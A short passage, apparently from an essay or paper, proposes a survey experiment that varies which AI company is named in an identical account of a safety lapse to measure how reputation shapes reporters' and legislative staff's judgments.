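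An experiment could isolate the effect of Anthropic's safety reputation better than any study of published stories. Researchers could give reporters or legislative staff an account of a safety lapse, name Anthropic in half the copies and OpenAI or Google in the rest, and ask how serious the lapse was and what they would want to check. Because the facts would be identical, any difference in the answers could not be due to better conduct or fuller disclosure. Schiff and Schiff's experiment on state legislators suggests that this method is practical, though it did not vary company names.
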